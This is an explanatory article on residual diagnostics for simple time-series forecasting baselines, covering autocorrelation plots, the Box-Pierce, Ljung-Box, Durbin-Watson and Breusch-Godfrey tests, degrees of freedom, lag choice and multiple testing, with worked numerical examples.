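# Residual diagnostics for judging whether a simple time-series forecast is good enough

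## What is a forecasting baseline, and what should its errors look like?

A time series is a set of measurements of one quantity in time order, usually at regular intervals, such as a country's beer production each quarter or the closing value of a share index each trading day. A forecasting baseline is a simple rule for predicting the next values of such a series. Forecasters compute it first and expect any more complex model to beat it, but many models don't. Morlidge found in 2014 that across several businesses, half of the forecasts did no better than a prediction of no change. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, gives this result as one reason to start with simple methods.

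Applying a baseline to past data gives one error for each value it would have predicted. Forecasters use residual diagnostics to check these errors. A pattern in the errors suggests that the baseline has missed something a richer model could use.

### The simple rules

Write $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the observed values, with $y_T$ the latest, and $\hat{y}_{T+h|T}$ for the forecast made at time $T$ of the value $h$ steps ahead. Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos set out four baselines in *Some simple forecasting methods*, a section of their textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*. The mean forecast is the average of the whole history, whatever the horizon:

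$$\hat{y}_{T+h|T} = \frac{y_1 + \dots + y_T}{T}$$

The naive forecast is the last observed value:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h|T} = y_T$$

The drift forecast starts from the last value and adds the average past change once for each step ahead:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h|T} = y_T + h\,\frac{y_T - y_1}{T-1}$$

The drift method is equivalent to drawing a straight line from the first observation to the last and extending it, so the observations in between don't affect the slope.

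The seasonal naive forecast is the latest value from the same season. If $m$ is the number of periods in a seasonal cycle (12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern), then

$$\hat{y}_{T+h|T} = y_{T+h-km}, \qquad k = \lfloor (h-1)/m \rfloor + 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The $k$ is there only to step back enough whole years to reach a value that already exists. From a December, a forecast 14 months ahead falls in a February; $k$ is 2, and the formula goes back 24 months from that February to the most recent one on record.

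Simple exponential smoothing is a fifth rule and slightly more elaborate. It sits between the naive forecast, which puts all its weight on the last value, and the mean forecast, which weights every value equally. As Hyndman and Athanasopoulos give it in *Simple exponential smoothing*, the one-step forecast is

$$\hat{y}_{T+1|T} = \alpha \left[\, y_T + (1-\alpha)\, y_{T-1} + (1-\alpha)^2\, y_{T-2} + \dots \right]$$

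with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the latest three observations get weights of 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula collapses into the naive forecast. The same rule has a shorter form: take the previous forecast and move it a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the value that actually occurred. Forecasts for all later horizons equal the one-step forecast, so the method suits series without trend or season.

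Each of these rules fits a particular kind of series. The mean forecast is best when the values scatter at random around a fixed level. The naive forecast is best for a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random shock, $y_t = y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$. The drift forecast is the natural choice for a random walk with drift, which adds a constant $\delta$ at every step; *Stationary Processes* gives the equation. The seasonal naive forecast is best when each value equals the one a full cycle earlier plus a random shock.

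If a series is a random walk, the naive forecast's error at time $t$ is exactly $\varepsilon_t$, the shock that nobody could have predicted from the series' past values. For any other series, the error also contains whatever the rule left out, which is why the errors are informative.

### Residuals and forecast errors

The fitted value $\hat{y}_{t|t-1}$ is the one-step forecast that a method gives for a value already in the data. The residual is the observed value minus the fitted value:

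$$e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_{t|t-1}$$

The residual at time $t$ looks like the error of a forecast made at time $t-1$, but it often makes the method seem slightly more accurate than it is, because the method's parameters may come from the whole series, including values later than $t$. The clearest example is the mean forecast, whose fitted value for the third observation is an average that includes that observation and all later ones.

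Exponential smoothing has the same weakness, though it is harder to see. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos apply it to Saudi Arabia's yearly oil production from 1996 to 2013, choosing $\alpha$ and the starting level to minimize the sum of squared residuals, which gives $\alpha = 0.83$. The fitted value for 1997 is 445.57 million tonnes against an actual 453.20, a residual of 7.63. Nobody could have issued that forecast in 1996, because the 0.83 depends on production in later years. The absolute residuals are on average about 7% smaller than those of the naive forecast, a small advantage for a method with two parameters fitted to 18 observations.

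A forecast error, unlike a residual, is the observed value minus a forecast made without using that value or anything later. Forecast errors can also be calculated for several steps ahead, while residuals cover only one. The naive and seasonal naive forecasts have no parameters to estimate, so their residuals are also one-step forecast errors, which makes them especially well suited to diagnosis.

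The difference between residuals and forecast errors tends to be larger when a method has many parameters and the series is short. In *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos compare the two for the drift method on a little under 300 days of the Dow Jones index of American shares, using the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. The residuals have an RMSE of 22.5 index points. When the drift is re-estimated each day from past data alone (rolling-origin evaluation, which a later section covers), the forecast errors have an RMSE of 22.7. The two figures are close because the method estimates only one parameter from hundreds of observations.

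Residuals can also be larger than the forecast errors that follow. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a set of University of New Mexico lecture slides based on the textbook, reports that the seasonal naive forecast for Australian quarterly beer production had a residual RMSE of 16.8 megalitres over 1992 to 2007, but an RMSE of only 14.3 over the next ten quarters. Those quarters were easier to predict. Residual size is at best a rough guide to future accuracy, and the diagnostics in the coming sections mostly concern the pattern of the residuals.

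### White noise and autocorrelation

Ideally, a forecast's errors show no pattern and resemble white noise, a series with zero mean, constant variance and no correlation between its values at different times. Knowing today's value of such a series doesn't help predict tomorrow's, at least with a linear rule.

To measure departures from it, forecasters use the autocorrelation at lag $k$, the correlation between a series and itself $k$ steps earlier. In *Autocorrelation* Hyndman and Athanasopoulos define it as

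$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}(y_t - \bar{y})(y_{t-k} - \bar{y})}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the series. For residuals, put $e_t$ in place of $y_t$. The beer series has $r_4 = 0.87$, because production peaks at the same time each year and quarters four apart resemble each other. It has $r_2 = -0.66$, because the troughs fall about half a year from the peaks. Strong autocorrelation of this sort in the raw data is good news, since a forecast can exploit it. In the residuals it means that the forecast has not done so.

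A plot of $r_k$ against $k$ is called a correlogram or ACF plot (for autocorrelation function). Even white noise produces small non-zero values by chance, so software draws limits at $\pm 2/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of observations. About 95% of the autocorrelations of a white noise series should fall inside these limits, so a plot of 20 lags should show roughly one value outside them even when nothing is wrong. With 50 observations, as in the *White noise* example, the limits are ±0.28, and with 250 they are about ±0.13.

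The partial autocorrelation at lag $k$ is the correlation between values $k$ steps apart that remains after accounting for the shorter lags. Suppose each value of a series is half the previous value plus fresh noise. Its autocorrelations are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, but the correlation at lag 2 exists only because each value depends on the one before it. The partial autocorrelation is therefore 0.5 at lag 1 and zero from lag 2 on. This helps in choosing the length of an autoregressive model, which predicts a series from a weighted sum of its own last $p$ values. NIST's *Partial Autocorrelation Plot* explains that the partial autocorrelations of a series that follows such a model are zero beyond lag $p$.

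Most formal checks of residuals test a null hypothesis, such as "these residuals are white noise". The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if that hypothesis were true. Stark (2016), in a comment on Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, explains that a small p-value means either the explanation under test is wrong, or it is right and something unlikely happened. A large p-value means only that the data do not contradict the hypothesis, and a short or noisy series will often not contradict a false hypothesis.

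### Four properties, two of them essential

Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's *Residual diagnostics* lists two essential properties for the residuals of a good forecasting method: no autocorrelation and a mean of zero. It is convenient, but not essential, for the residuals to also have constant variance and a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. White noise has zero mean, constant variance and no autocorrelation by definition, but it doesn't have to be normally distributed.

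Autocorrelation in the residuals means the forecast has left out useful information. Suppose the naive forecast of a shop's monthly sales leaves residuals with $r_1 = 0.5$, and this month's sales were 10 units above the forecast. The best straight-line guess is that next month's sales will be 5 units above their forecast, so adding 5 to that forecast would make it more accurate on average. Forecasts with autocorrelated residuals are still right on average, but OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model* (third edition) calls them inefficient and adds that their prediction intervals, the ranges meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, will usually be wider than necessary.

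A non-zero mean is bias: the forecasts run too high or too low on average. The repair is easy. If the residuals average $m$, add $m$ to every forecast. For the naive forecast this repair turns out to be a method already on the list. Its residuals are the changes from one period to the next, and when they are summed the intermediate values cancel, so

$$m = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}(y_t - y_{t-1}) = \frac{y_T - y_1}{T-1}$$

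which is the slope in the drift formula. At one step ahead, a naive forecast with its bias removed is the drift forecast. The residuals of the drift and mean forecasts, meanwhile, average zero by construction, whatever the data, so passing this particular check tells a forecaster nothing about either of them.

The two convenient properties, constant variance and normality, concern the prediction intervals. The usual 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the residuals. This assumes that the errors have the same standard deviation in every period and that they are normally distributed, which is where the 1.96 comes from. If the errors are twice as spread out in some months as in others, a single standard deviation gives intervals that are too narrow in the more variable months and too wide in the less variable ones. The forecast itself may still be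 as good as any. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos write that a method that fails on variance or normality "cannot necessarily be improved". A Box-Cox transformation (a family of power transformations that includes the logarithm) sometimes helps. Otherwise, the forecaster needs another way to compute the intervals.

The New Mexico slides are less precise on this point. They include constant variance in their definition of white noise, then state that residuals that are not white noise contain information that should go into the forecasts. This is right for autocorrelation and bias, but changing variance should be reflected in the width of the prediction interval and may not help the central forecast.

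A method whose residuals lack either essential property can be improved, but one whose residuals have both may still be far from the best available. Several methods can pass both checks on the same data, so the textbook advises against using the checks to choose between them.

### A baseline that passes, nearly

The textbook's worked example is the naive forecast for the Dow Jones index over 250 trading days ending on 15 July 1994. The residuals are the daily changes in the index. Their mean is very close to zero, their spread stays much the same across the period, and no autocorrelation stands out on the plot. The Ljung-Box test, covered in the next section, checks the first several autocorrelations together. It gives a p-value of 0.4 over ten lags, so the residuals are not distinguishable from white noise. In the New Mexico slides, the same test on naive-forecast residuals for Google's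 2015 share price gives a p-value of 0.64.

The histogram's left tail is a little too long for a normal curve, meaning that the index had more large one-day falls than a normal distribution would predict. The textbook concludes that the forecasts will probably be quite good, but that intervals that assume normality may be inaccurate. This matters to someone who holds reserves against a bad day, because the normal curve underestimates how often large falls happen, but not to someone who wants only tomorrow's expected value.

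Although the naive forecast passed the residual checks, the drift forecast was more accurate over the following 42 days. With all forecasts made on 15 July, the naive forecast had an RMSE of 62.0 index points and the drift forecast 53.7. A mean daily change too small to notice in the residuals is multiplied by 42 by the last day. This is weak evidence for the drift forecast, though, because all 42 errors come from one starting date and one path of the index, which happened on the whole to keep moving in the same direction as before.

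### When a model counts as adequate

The textbook's list doesn't specify how much imperfection is tolerable. The usual answer goes back to George Box and Gwilym Jenkins, whose 1970 book made model building a cycle of picking a tentative model, estimating it, checking it, and modifying it if the check reveals a serious problem. The chapter on checking in the fourth edition of *Time Series Analysis* says that "testing goodness of fit" only partly describes the activity. A pass or fail result is of little use to someone who has to build the next model, because they need to know how the current one falls short.

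McLeod (1993), in *Parsimony, Model Adequacy and Periodic Correlation in Time Series Forecasting*, defines a model as adequate if it incorporates all relevant information and, once fitted to the data, shows "no important significant departures from the statistical assumptions". McLeod defines parsimony as choosing the simplest possible model. Together, these definitions mean that the task is to choose the simplest model that is adequate.

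Both adjectives in "important significant" are needed. A departure is significant if chance is an unlikely explanation for it, and important if it is large enough to affect the forecasts. A departure can be significant without being important. OTexts describes a regression model for quarterly US consumption whose residuals fail the Ljung-Box test at the 5% level, with a p-value of 0.042 and a visible spike at lag 7. The correlation is small, and OTexts says it is unlikely to noticeably affect the forecasts or their intervals. By McLeod's definition, that spike alone would not make the model inadequate.

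Cryer and Chan describe a check for parsimony in *Model Diagnostics*, a chapter of their time-series textbook. They fit a slightly larger model that contains the simple one as a special case, and test whether the extra parameter differs from zero. For 35 measurements of a colour property from an industrial process, a model that used only the previous value left residuals close to white noise. Adding the value before that gave a coefficient of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero, so they kept the smaller model. By the same logic, a forecaster choosing a baseline starts with the naive forecast, which has no parameters to estimate, and moves up to drift, which has one, or exponential smoothing, which has two, only when the residuals justify it.

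Whether a model appears adequate depends on which checks have been run. McLeod fitted a standard seasonal model to the monthly flow of the Saugeen River in Ontario from 1915 to 1976, and it passed every diagnostic in Box and Jenkins's book. He then computed the lag-1 autocorrelation of the residuals separately for each calendar month, since correlations of opposite sign in different months can cancel in the overall figure. For an adequate model, his test statistic should exceed 21 only about one time in twenty, but it was 59.6.

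## How do you test for autocorrelation in the residuals?

Forecasters usually look at the autocorrelation plot of the residuals first, then compute a single statistic that covers several lags. For regressions, they can also use the Durbin-Watson or Breusch-Godfrey test. The choice between these two depends mainly on whether the regression includes earlier values of the series it predicts.

### Where the plot limits come from

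The plot limits of $\pm 2/\sqrt{T}$ are rounded from $\pm 1.96/\sqrt{T}$. They are based on the assumption that the residuals are independent draws from one distribution with finite variance. LibreTexts' *Assessing the Residuals* explains that in a long series each autocorrelation $r_k$ is then approximately normal with mean zero and variance $1/T$. Each $r_k$ therefore falls outside $\pm 1.96/\sqrt{T}$ about one time in twenty.

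The autocorrelations of white noise are nearly independent of each other, so you can calculate how unusual a given plot is. At least one of 20 lags crosses the limits in about 64% of white-noise plots ($1 - 0.95^{20}$), and three or more cross in about 8%. A single crossing is weak evidence of a pattern unless it is far outside the limits or at a lag where a pattern is likely anyway, such as lag 1, or lag 12 in monthly data.

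You can also miss a pattern in the plot if it is spread over many lags. With 100 residuals the limits are ±0.196, so ten autocorrelations of 0.15 would all fall inside them. White noise would produce ten values that are jointly this large only a little over 1% of the time.

### Box-Pierce and Ljung-Box

Statisticians call a test that pools several lags a portmanteau test. George Box and David Pierce proposed the best-known early one in 1970. Dividing $r_k$ by its standard deviation, $1/\sqrt{T}$, gives a roughly standard normal variable. Box and Pierce squared these variables and added them up over the first $h$ lags ($h$ here is a number of lags, not a forecast horizon):

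$$Q = T\sum_{k=1}^{h} r_k^2$$

The sum of $h$ squared independent standard normal variables follows a chi-squared distribution with $h$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $h$. For ten lags the 5% critical value is 18.31, and $Q$ exceeds it about one time in twenty when the residuals are white noise. The ten autocorrelations of 0.15 give $Q = 100 \times 10 \times 0.0225 = 22.5$, so the test rejects white noise even though no single autocorrelation crosses its limits.

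The weak point is the variance of $1/T$, which is only an approximation. In Ljung and Box (1977), in *On a Measure of Lack of Fit in Time Series Models*, the variance for white noise is

$$\operatorname{Var}(r_k) = \frac{T-k}{T(T+2)}$$

which shrinks as the lag grows. The numerator of $r_k$ adds up only $T-k$ products, because the first $k$ residuals have no partner $k$ steps earlier, while the denominator adds up all $T$ squares. With 50 residuals, the variance at lag 20 is 0.0115, but Box and Pierce's formula assumes 0.02. A term that should contribute 1 to the sum on average contributes only 0.58, so $Q$ comes out too small and the test rejects too rarely. Dividing each squared autocorrelation by its own variance gives the Ljung-Box statistic:

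$$Q^* = T(T+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{r_k^2}{T-k}$$

Long lags now get more weight than short ones. In a long series with few lags the two formulas nearly agree.

To compare them, Ljung and Box simulated 4,000 series for each combination of length and lags. They fitted the correct model, an autoregression on the previous value, so every rejection was a false alarm. The size of a test is its rate of false alarms, and here it should have been 5%:

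| Length of series | Lags | Box-Pierce | Ljung-Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| 50 | 20 | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| 100 | 20 | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 30 | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| 200 | 10 | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 30 | 2.9% | 5.9% |

Davies, Triggs and Newbold objected in 1977 that the Ljung-Box statistic varies more than a chi-squared variable should, and Ljung and Box agreed. With 50 observations and 20 lags, its variance in the simulation was 47.8, compared with a theoretical 38. But its mean was 18.6, close to the theoretical 19, while the Box-Pierce mean was only 14.0. The low mean distorted the Box-Pierce test more than the extra variance distorted Ljung-Box. The table still shows an effect of the extra variance, with Ljung-Box rejecting somewhat too often when there are many lags relative to the length of the series.

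### A worked example

For example, 200 residuals from a naive forecast might have autocorrelations of -0.40, 0.05, -0.03, 0.02 and 0.04 at lags 1 to 5. The plot limits are $\pm 1.96/\sqrt{200}$, or ±0.139. The first autocorrelation is 5.7 standard deviations from zero, far outside the limits, and the other four are well inside them.

For the Ljung-Box statistic, $T(T+2) = 200 \times 202 = 40{,}400$, and so

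$$Q^* = 40{,}400\left(\frac{0.1600}{199} + \frac{0.0025}{198} + \frac{0.0009}{197} + \frac{0.0004}{196} + \frac{0.0016}{195}\right)$$

The five terms are 32.48, 0.51, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.33, which add up to about 33.6. The naive forecast has no estimated parameters, so the reference distribution is chi-squared with five degrees of freedom, which has a 5% critical value of 11.07. White noise would give a statistic this large about three times in a million. The Box-Pierce statistic is 33.1, which leads to the same decision.

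Nearly all of the 33.6 comes from lag 1. The negative sign means that a rise in the series tends to be followed by a partial fall. After a residual of +10, for example, the best straight-line guess for the next one is -4. The naive forecast carries each movement forward in full, although part of it usually reverses. The test shows that this pattern is very unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy could be gained by using the pattern, which a later section calculates.

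### Degrees of freedom

The critical value changes if the residuals come from a fitted model. An ARMA (autoregressive moving average) model predicts each value from a weighted sum of the last $p$ values and the last $q$ errors. Fitting the weights to make the residuals small also removes some autocorrelation that was there only by chance. Even when the model is correct, the autocorrelations of its residuals are therefore closer to zero than those of white noise. Box and Pierce showed that estimating the weights lowers the expected value of the statistic by about $p+q$, so the critical value should come from a chi-squared distribution with $h-p-q$ degrees of freedom.

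Most of the loss occurs at the shortest lags. For an autoregression on the previous value with a weight of 0.5, the expected contribution to the statistic drops by 0.75 at lag 1, 0.19 at lag 2 and 0.05 at lag 3, and the losses over all lags add up to 1. For this model, the standard deviation of $r_1$ is half of $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the usual plot limits at lag 1 are twice as wide as they should be.

The correction can be large when the test uses few lags. If the five autocorrelations in the example had come from a model with one autoregressive and one moving average weight, the test would have had three degrees of freedom and a critical value of 7.81 instead of 11.07. At least one degree of freedom has to remain, so testing a model with two weights requires at least three lags.

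Practice has differed over whether to count the constant, the fixed term that sets a model's average level or its drift. *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test* (Hyndman, 2014) subtracts the number of parameters estimated in the model, with no exception for the constant. *ARIMA model validation* (Dufour, 2008) states that $p+q$ excludes it. A constant shifts all the residuals up or down equally and hardly affects the correlation between them, so estimating it doesn't reduce the statistic the way estimating the weights does.

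Hyndman later stopped counting the constant. In *ARIMA*, a thread on a forum for users of the statistical language R, Amarjit asked how to obtain the number to subtract for a textbook model of Australian cement production. The model had five weights and a constant, and the textbook subtracted six. Hyndman replied that he had recently discovered that Ljung and Box did not count the constant, and that he had updated the book. With 16 lags, the correction raises the degrees of freedom from 10 to 11 and the critical value from 18.31 to 19.68, so the old practice made the test reject slightly too often.

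The simple baselines need no subtraction from the degrees of freedom, because the naive and seasonal naive forecasts have no estimated parameters and the mean and drift forecasts have only a constant. The right number is less clear for simple exponential smoothing. It gives the same forecasts as a model with one moving average weight fitted to the changes in the series, which is an argument for subtracting one. Hyndman wrote in the forum thread that the right number is unclear for models outside the ARMA family. *Check that residuals from a time series model look like white noise* documents his R function, which subtracts nothing for those models.

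According to R Documentation's *Box-Pierce and Ljung-Box Tests*, R's built-in function subtracts no degrees of freedom unless the user specifies how many to subtract. It also defaults to the Box-Pierce formula and to a single lag.

### How many lags to include

A test over $h$ lags can't detect a correlation beyond lag $h$. The regression for US consumption in the previous section failed its ten-lag test because of a spike at lag 7, which a five-lag test would have missed. But adding lags can also hide a real correlation, because each lag with no real correlation usually adds less to the statistic than to the critical value. Suppose the first autocorrelation in the worked example had been -0.20 instead of -0.40. Tested alone, lag 1 would give a statistic of 8.1 against a critical value of 3.84, and the residuals would clearly fail. Over five lags, the statistic would be 9.2 against 11.07,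 and they would pass.

Ljung and Box measured this dilution by simulating power, the share of faulty models that a test catches. They generated series of 100 values in which each value depended on the previous two, and fitted a model that used only one. In one case, with a weight of -0.35 on the omitted value, the Ljung-Box test caught the fault 72% of the time with 10 lags, 62% with 20 and 57% with 30. Fitting the larger model and testing its extra weight, as Cryer and Chan did with their colour measurements, caught it 94% of the time. When a forecaster suspects a particular omission, testing for it directly works much better than a portmanteau test.

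In general, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos recommended testing 10 lags for non-seasonal data and $2m$ lags for seasonal data, where $m$ is the length of the season (24 lags for monthly data). Correlation often remains at multiples of the seasonal lag, so they wanted the test to include at least two of those multiples.

Burns (2002), in *Robustness of the Ljung-Box Test and its Rank Equivalent*, found a much stricter limit, concluding with some caution that the test starts to deteriorate when the number of lags exceeds 5% of the length of the series. If a test works properly, its p-values for white noise are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Burns checked this by simulating 10,000 white noise series for each combination of length and number of lags. With series of 100 values, the test passed at 5 lags but failed at 15 and 50. With series of 1,000 values, it passed even at 50 lags.

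The two rules differ most for seasonal data. For ten years of monthly values, Hyndman's rule gives 24 lags and Burns's gives 6, which is too few to reach the first seasonal lag, at 12. Reaching that lag under Burns's rule requires 240 observations, or 20 years of data.

Hyndman called Burns's criterion "unnecessarily restrictive". A forecaster who rejects at the 5% level needs p-values below 0.05 to occur 5% of the time, and it doesn't matter whether the p-values between, say, 0.4 and 0.6 are slightly too common. Hyndman repeated the simulation with 10,000 white noise series at each of four lengths, and recorded both the evenness of the p-values and the actual rate of false alarms:

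- At $T = 20$ the p-values failed the evenness check for every number of lags, yet the false alarm rate was reasonably good up to about 5 lags.
- At $T = 50$ they failed it for all but a few numbers of lags. With 10 lags the false alarm rate was about 6.5% instead of 5%.
- At $T = 100$ the evenness check gave much the same result, and the false alarm rate with 10 lags was about 6%.
- At $T = 1000$ the p-values were even up to about 35 lags, and the false alarm rate was still not far from 5% with 100 lags.

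Burns's own figures support Hyndman here. For 100 observations and 15 lags, the largest gap between the actual and ideal distributions of p-values was 2.1 percentage points. With 10,000 simulated series, that gap is statistically significant, but it would rarely change a forecaster's decision. At 50 lags the gap was 5.8 points, which is harder to dismiss.

The simulation led Hyndman to modify his rule for short series. His R function now uses 10 lags, or $2m$ for seasonal data, unless one fifth of the series length is smaller, in which case it uses that. It then raises the number if necessary to leave at least three degrees of freedom. A monthly series needs 120 residuals before the function uses the full 24 lags.

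Using a very large number of lags causes problems because the autocorrelations of a single series are not fully independent. Deviations from the mean add up to zero, and squaring that sum shows that the autocorrelations at lags 1 to $T-1$ add up to exactly -1/2. Hassani and Yeganegi (2019), in *Sum of squared ACF and the Ljung–Box statistics*, used this fact to study how much the test result depends on the number of lags, and used Bitcoin returns to confirm that the result is sensitive to that choice.

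No rule for choosing the number of lags is generally accepted. *Portmanteau Goodness-of-Fit Tests in the Presence of Simple, Mixed, and Multiple Seasonal* (2026) lists recommendations of 5 lags, 20 lags and the natural logarithm of the series length, as well as an automatic procedure that uses the data to choose, and notes that none is best in every case. The choice makes no difference for the 200 residuals in the example. The logarithm rule gives 5 lags, and both Hyndman's and Burns's rules give 10. Even with 20 lags, the statistic would be at least 33.6, because adding lags can't lower it, and that exceeds the critical value of 31.41. In closer cases the result may depend on the rule, so a forecaster should fix the number of lags before seeing the results. Trying different numbers until a test rejects produces extra false alarms, as the next section explains.

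### The Durbin-Watson test

The Durbin-Watson test dates from 1950, two decades before Box and Pierce's, and many regression programs still print it. It covers lag 1 only. For residuals $e_t$ the statistic is

$$d = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{T}(e_t - e_{t-1})^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t^2}$$

Multiplying out the square gives approximately $d = 2(1 - r_1)$, so $d$ is near 2 when the residuals are uncorrelated, closer to 0 when they are positively autocorrelated, and closer to 4 when they are negatively autocorrelated. In the worked example, $d$ is about 2.8. In large samples $d$ is roughly normal with mean 2 and variance $4/T$, so 2.8 is 5.7 standard deviations above the mean. On the autocorrelation plot, $r_1$ is the same number of standard deviations from zero, because $d$ and $r_1$ contain almost the same information.

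Durbin-Watson is most useful for short regressions, where its critical values account for the predictors. Uyanto (2020), in *Power Comparisons of Five Most Commonly Used Autocorrelation Tests*, simulated regressions on a time trend whose errors had a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.4. With 30 observations, Durbin-Watson detected the autocorrelation in 49% of samples, Ljung-Box at one lag in 34% and Breusch-Godfrey in 32%. With 100 observations, all three detected it at least 95% of the time.

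Baum and Schaffer (2013), in *A general approach to testing for autocorrelation*, warn that people can mistake a pass at lag 1 for evidence that the residuals have no autocorrelation at any lag. Quarterly residuals with a strong correlation at lag 4 and none at lag 1 would have a Durbin-Watson $d$ close to 2. Durbin-Watson is a reasonable replacement for Ljung-Box when the regression is short, you suspect autocorrelation only at lag 1, and the predictors don't include earlier values of the target.

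### Regressions that use earlier values of the target

Suppose that a forecaster predicts sales from last month's sales:

$$y_t = \beta_1 + \beta_2 y_{t-1} + u_t$$

and that the errors $u_t$ are autocorrelated. Last month's sales contain last month's error, so the predictor is correlated with the current error. Least squares, the usual fitting method, chooses the $\beta_2$ that makes the residuals as small as possible, and so part of the autocorrelation in the errors ends up in the estimate of $\beta_2$. The residuals look cleaner than the errors really are.

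Uyanto also simulated this case, with $\beta_2 = -0.7$ and a lag-1 error autocorrelation of 0.4. In a long series with these settings, the estimate of $\beta_2$ settles at about -0.42 instead of -0.7, and the lag-1 autocorrelation of the residuals is only about 0.12. The plot limits for 100 observations are ±0.196, so in most samples of that size the lag-1 autocorrelation would fall within them. According to the documentation for SAS, a statistics package, the Durbin-Watson statistic is likewise biased towards 2 and loses power when the predictors include an earlier value of the target.

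Breusch and Godfrey independently published a test in 1978 that avoids the problem. It has three steps:

1. Fit the regression and save the residuals $e_t$.
2. Fit a second regression that predicts $e_t$ from all the original predictors and from the previous $h$ residuals, $e_{t-1}, \dots, e_{t-h}$.
3. Take the $R^2$ of the second regression, the share of the variance in $e_t$ that it explains, and compare $(T-h)R^2$ with a chi-squared distribution with $h$ degrees of freedom.

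With 100 observations and four lags, the test rejects at the 5% level if the second regression explains more than about 10% of the variance. Step 2 includes the original predictors so that the regression can separate the effect of $y_{t-1}$ from that of earlier residuals, which the first regression mixed together. Godfrey (1978), in *Testing Against General Autoregressive and Moving Average Error Models*, showed that the same test applies whether the errors depend on their own last $h$ values or on the last $h$ random shocks. The forecaster doesn't have to choose between these forms before testing, but a rejection doesn't show which is present.

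Uyanto's results for 100 observations show how often each test rejected at the 5% level. The columns headed 0 contain false alarms, and those headed 0.4 contain correct detections:

| Test | Time trend, error autocorrelation 0 | Time trend, 0.4 | Earlier target, 0 | Earlier target, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durbin-Watson | 4.9% | 96.8% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| Breusch-Godfrey | 5.0% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |
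| Ljung-Box | 5.2% | 95.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% |

Ljung-Box can perform better than the last column suggests. Uyanto tested only one lag and did not subtract a degree of freedom for the model's one autoregressive weight. Ljung and Box's own power simulation was similar but somewhat easier, also with 100 observations and a model that omitted one earlier value. With ten lags and the proper subtraction, the test detected the omission 72% of the time. For a pure ARMA model, Ljung-Box is still a sound choice if the forecaster includes enough lags and corrects the degrees of freedom.

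The correction doesn't apply to a regression that combines earlier values of the target with other predictors, such as price or temperature. Baum and Schaffer explain that using Ljung-Box on regression residuals requires strictly exogenous predictors, meaning ones unrelated to the errors in every period. An earlier value of the target cannot meet this condition, because it contains an earlier error. Breusch-Godfrey requires only that the predictors be unrelated to the current and later errors. An older test, which James Durbin proposed in 1970, regresses the residuals on the original predictors and the previous residual, then tests the weight on that residual. This amounts to Breusch-Godfrey with one lag.

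Hyndman's R function applies Breusch-Godfrey by default to every ordinary regression, whether or not it includes earlier values of the target, and Ljung-Box to other models. The choice makes little difference with predictors such as a time trend, where the two tests came within about three percentage points of each other in Uyanto's simulations at every sample size from 30 up.

Neither test is good at showing which lags are correlated. Baum and Schaffer regress investment on four earlier values of income and run Breusch-Godfrey over one lag, then two, and so on up to eight. Every test overwhelmingly rejects the hypothesis of no autocorrelation, but nearly all the evidence comes from lag 1, since the statistic is already 64.5 with one lag and reaches only 66.6 with eight. A more general test, which Cumby and Huizinga published in 1992, can allow for correlation at the shorter lags and check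 for it at the next one. On the same regression, it finds correlation at lag 4 after allowing for the first three lags (p = 0.016), but no clear evidence of it at lag 5 (p = 0.073).

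## When do autocorrelation tests mislead?

An autocorrelation test can flag residuals that no forecast could improve on, or miss a pattern worth using. Most false alarms can be corrected, but missed patterns are harder to deal with because a short series may not contain enough data to reveal them.

### Testing many lags in turn

The critical values in the previous section apply to a single test with the number of lags fixed in advance, but software often prints results for many tests. X-12-ARIMA, a seasonal adjustment program from the US Census Bureau, by default prints the Ljung-Box statistic for each number of lags up to 24. A forecaster who rejects the model when any of these statistics exceeds its critical value is running more than 20 tests.

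McElroy and Monsell (2014), in *The multiple testing problem for Box-Pierce statistics*, measured how often testing at many lags gives a false alarm. They simulated 5,000 monthly series of each length from a seasonal model with two moving average weights, and fitted the correct model to each one. In about 28% of the series, at least one Ljung-Box statistic crossed its usual 5% critical value. The two weights use up two degrees of freedom, which leaves 22 tests. If those tests were independent, at least one would give a false alarm 68% of the time. The actual rate is lower because each statistic contains all the terms of the one before it, plus one new term.

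Their correction divides the 5% equally along the sequence. With $M$ statistics, each step gets the same probability of rejecting a correct model that has passed every step so far:

$$\alpha_0 = 1 - (1 - 0.05)^{1/M}$$

For 24 statistics this is 0.21%. The critical values then come from simulation:

1. Draw a large number of sets of 24 statistics (McElroy and Monsell used 100,000 for real data) from the joint distribution they follow when the model is correct.
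2. Choose the critical value at lag 1 so that 0.21% of the sets exceed it, and discard those sets.
3. Choose the critical value at lag 2 so that 0.21% of the remaining sets exceed it, discard those, and continue to lag 24.

The correction brought the false alarm rate close to its target:

| Intended rate | Usual values, 10 years | Corrected, 10 years | Usual values, 20 years | Corrected, 20 years |
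|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 27.7% | 5.6% | 28.2% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 44.1% | 11.0% | 45.6% | 10.4% |

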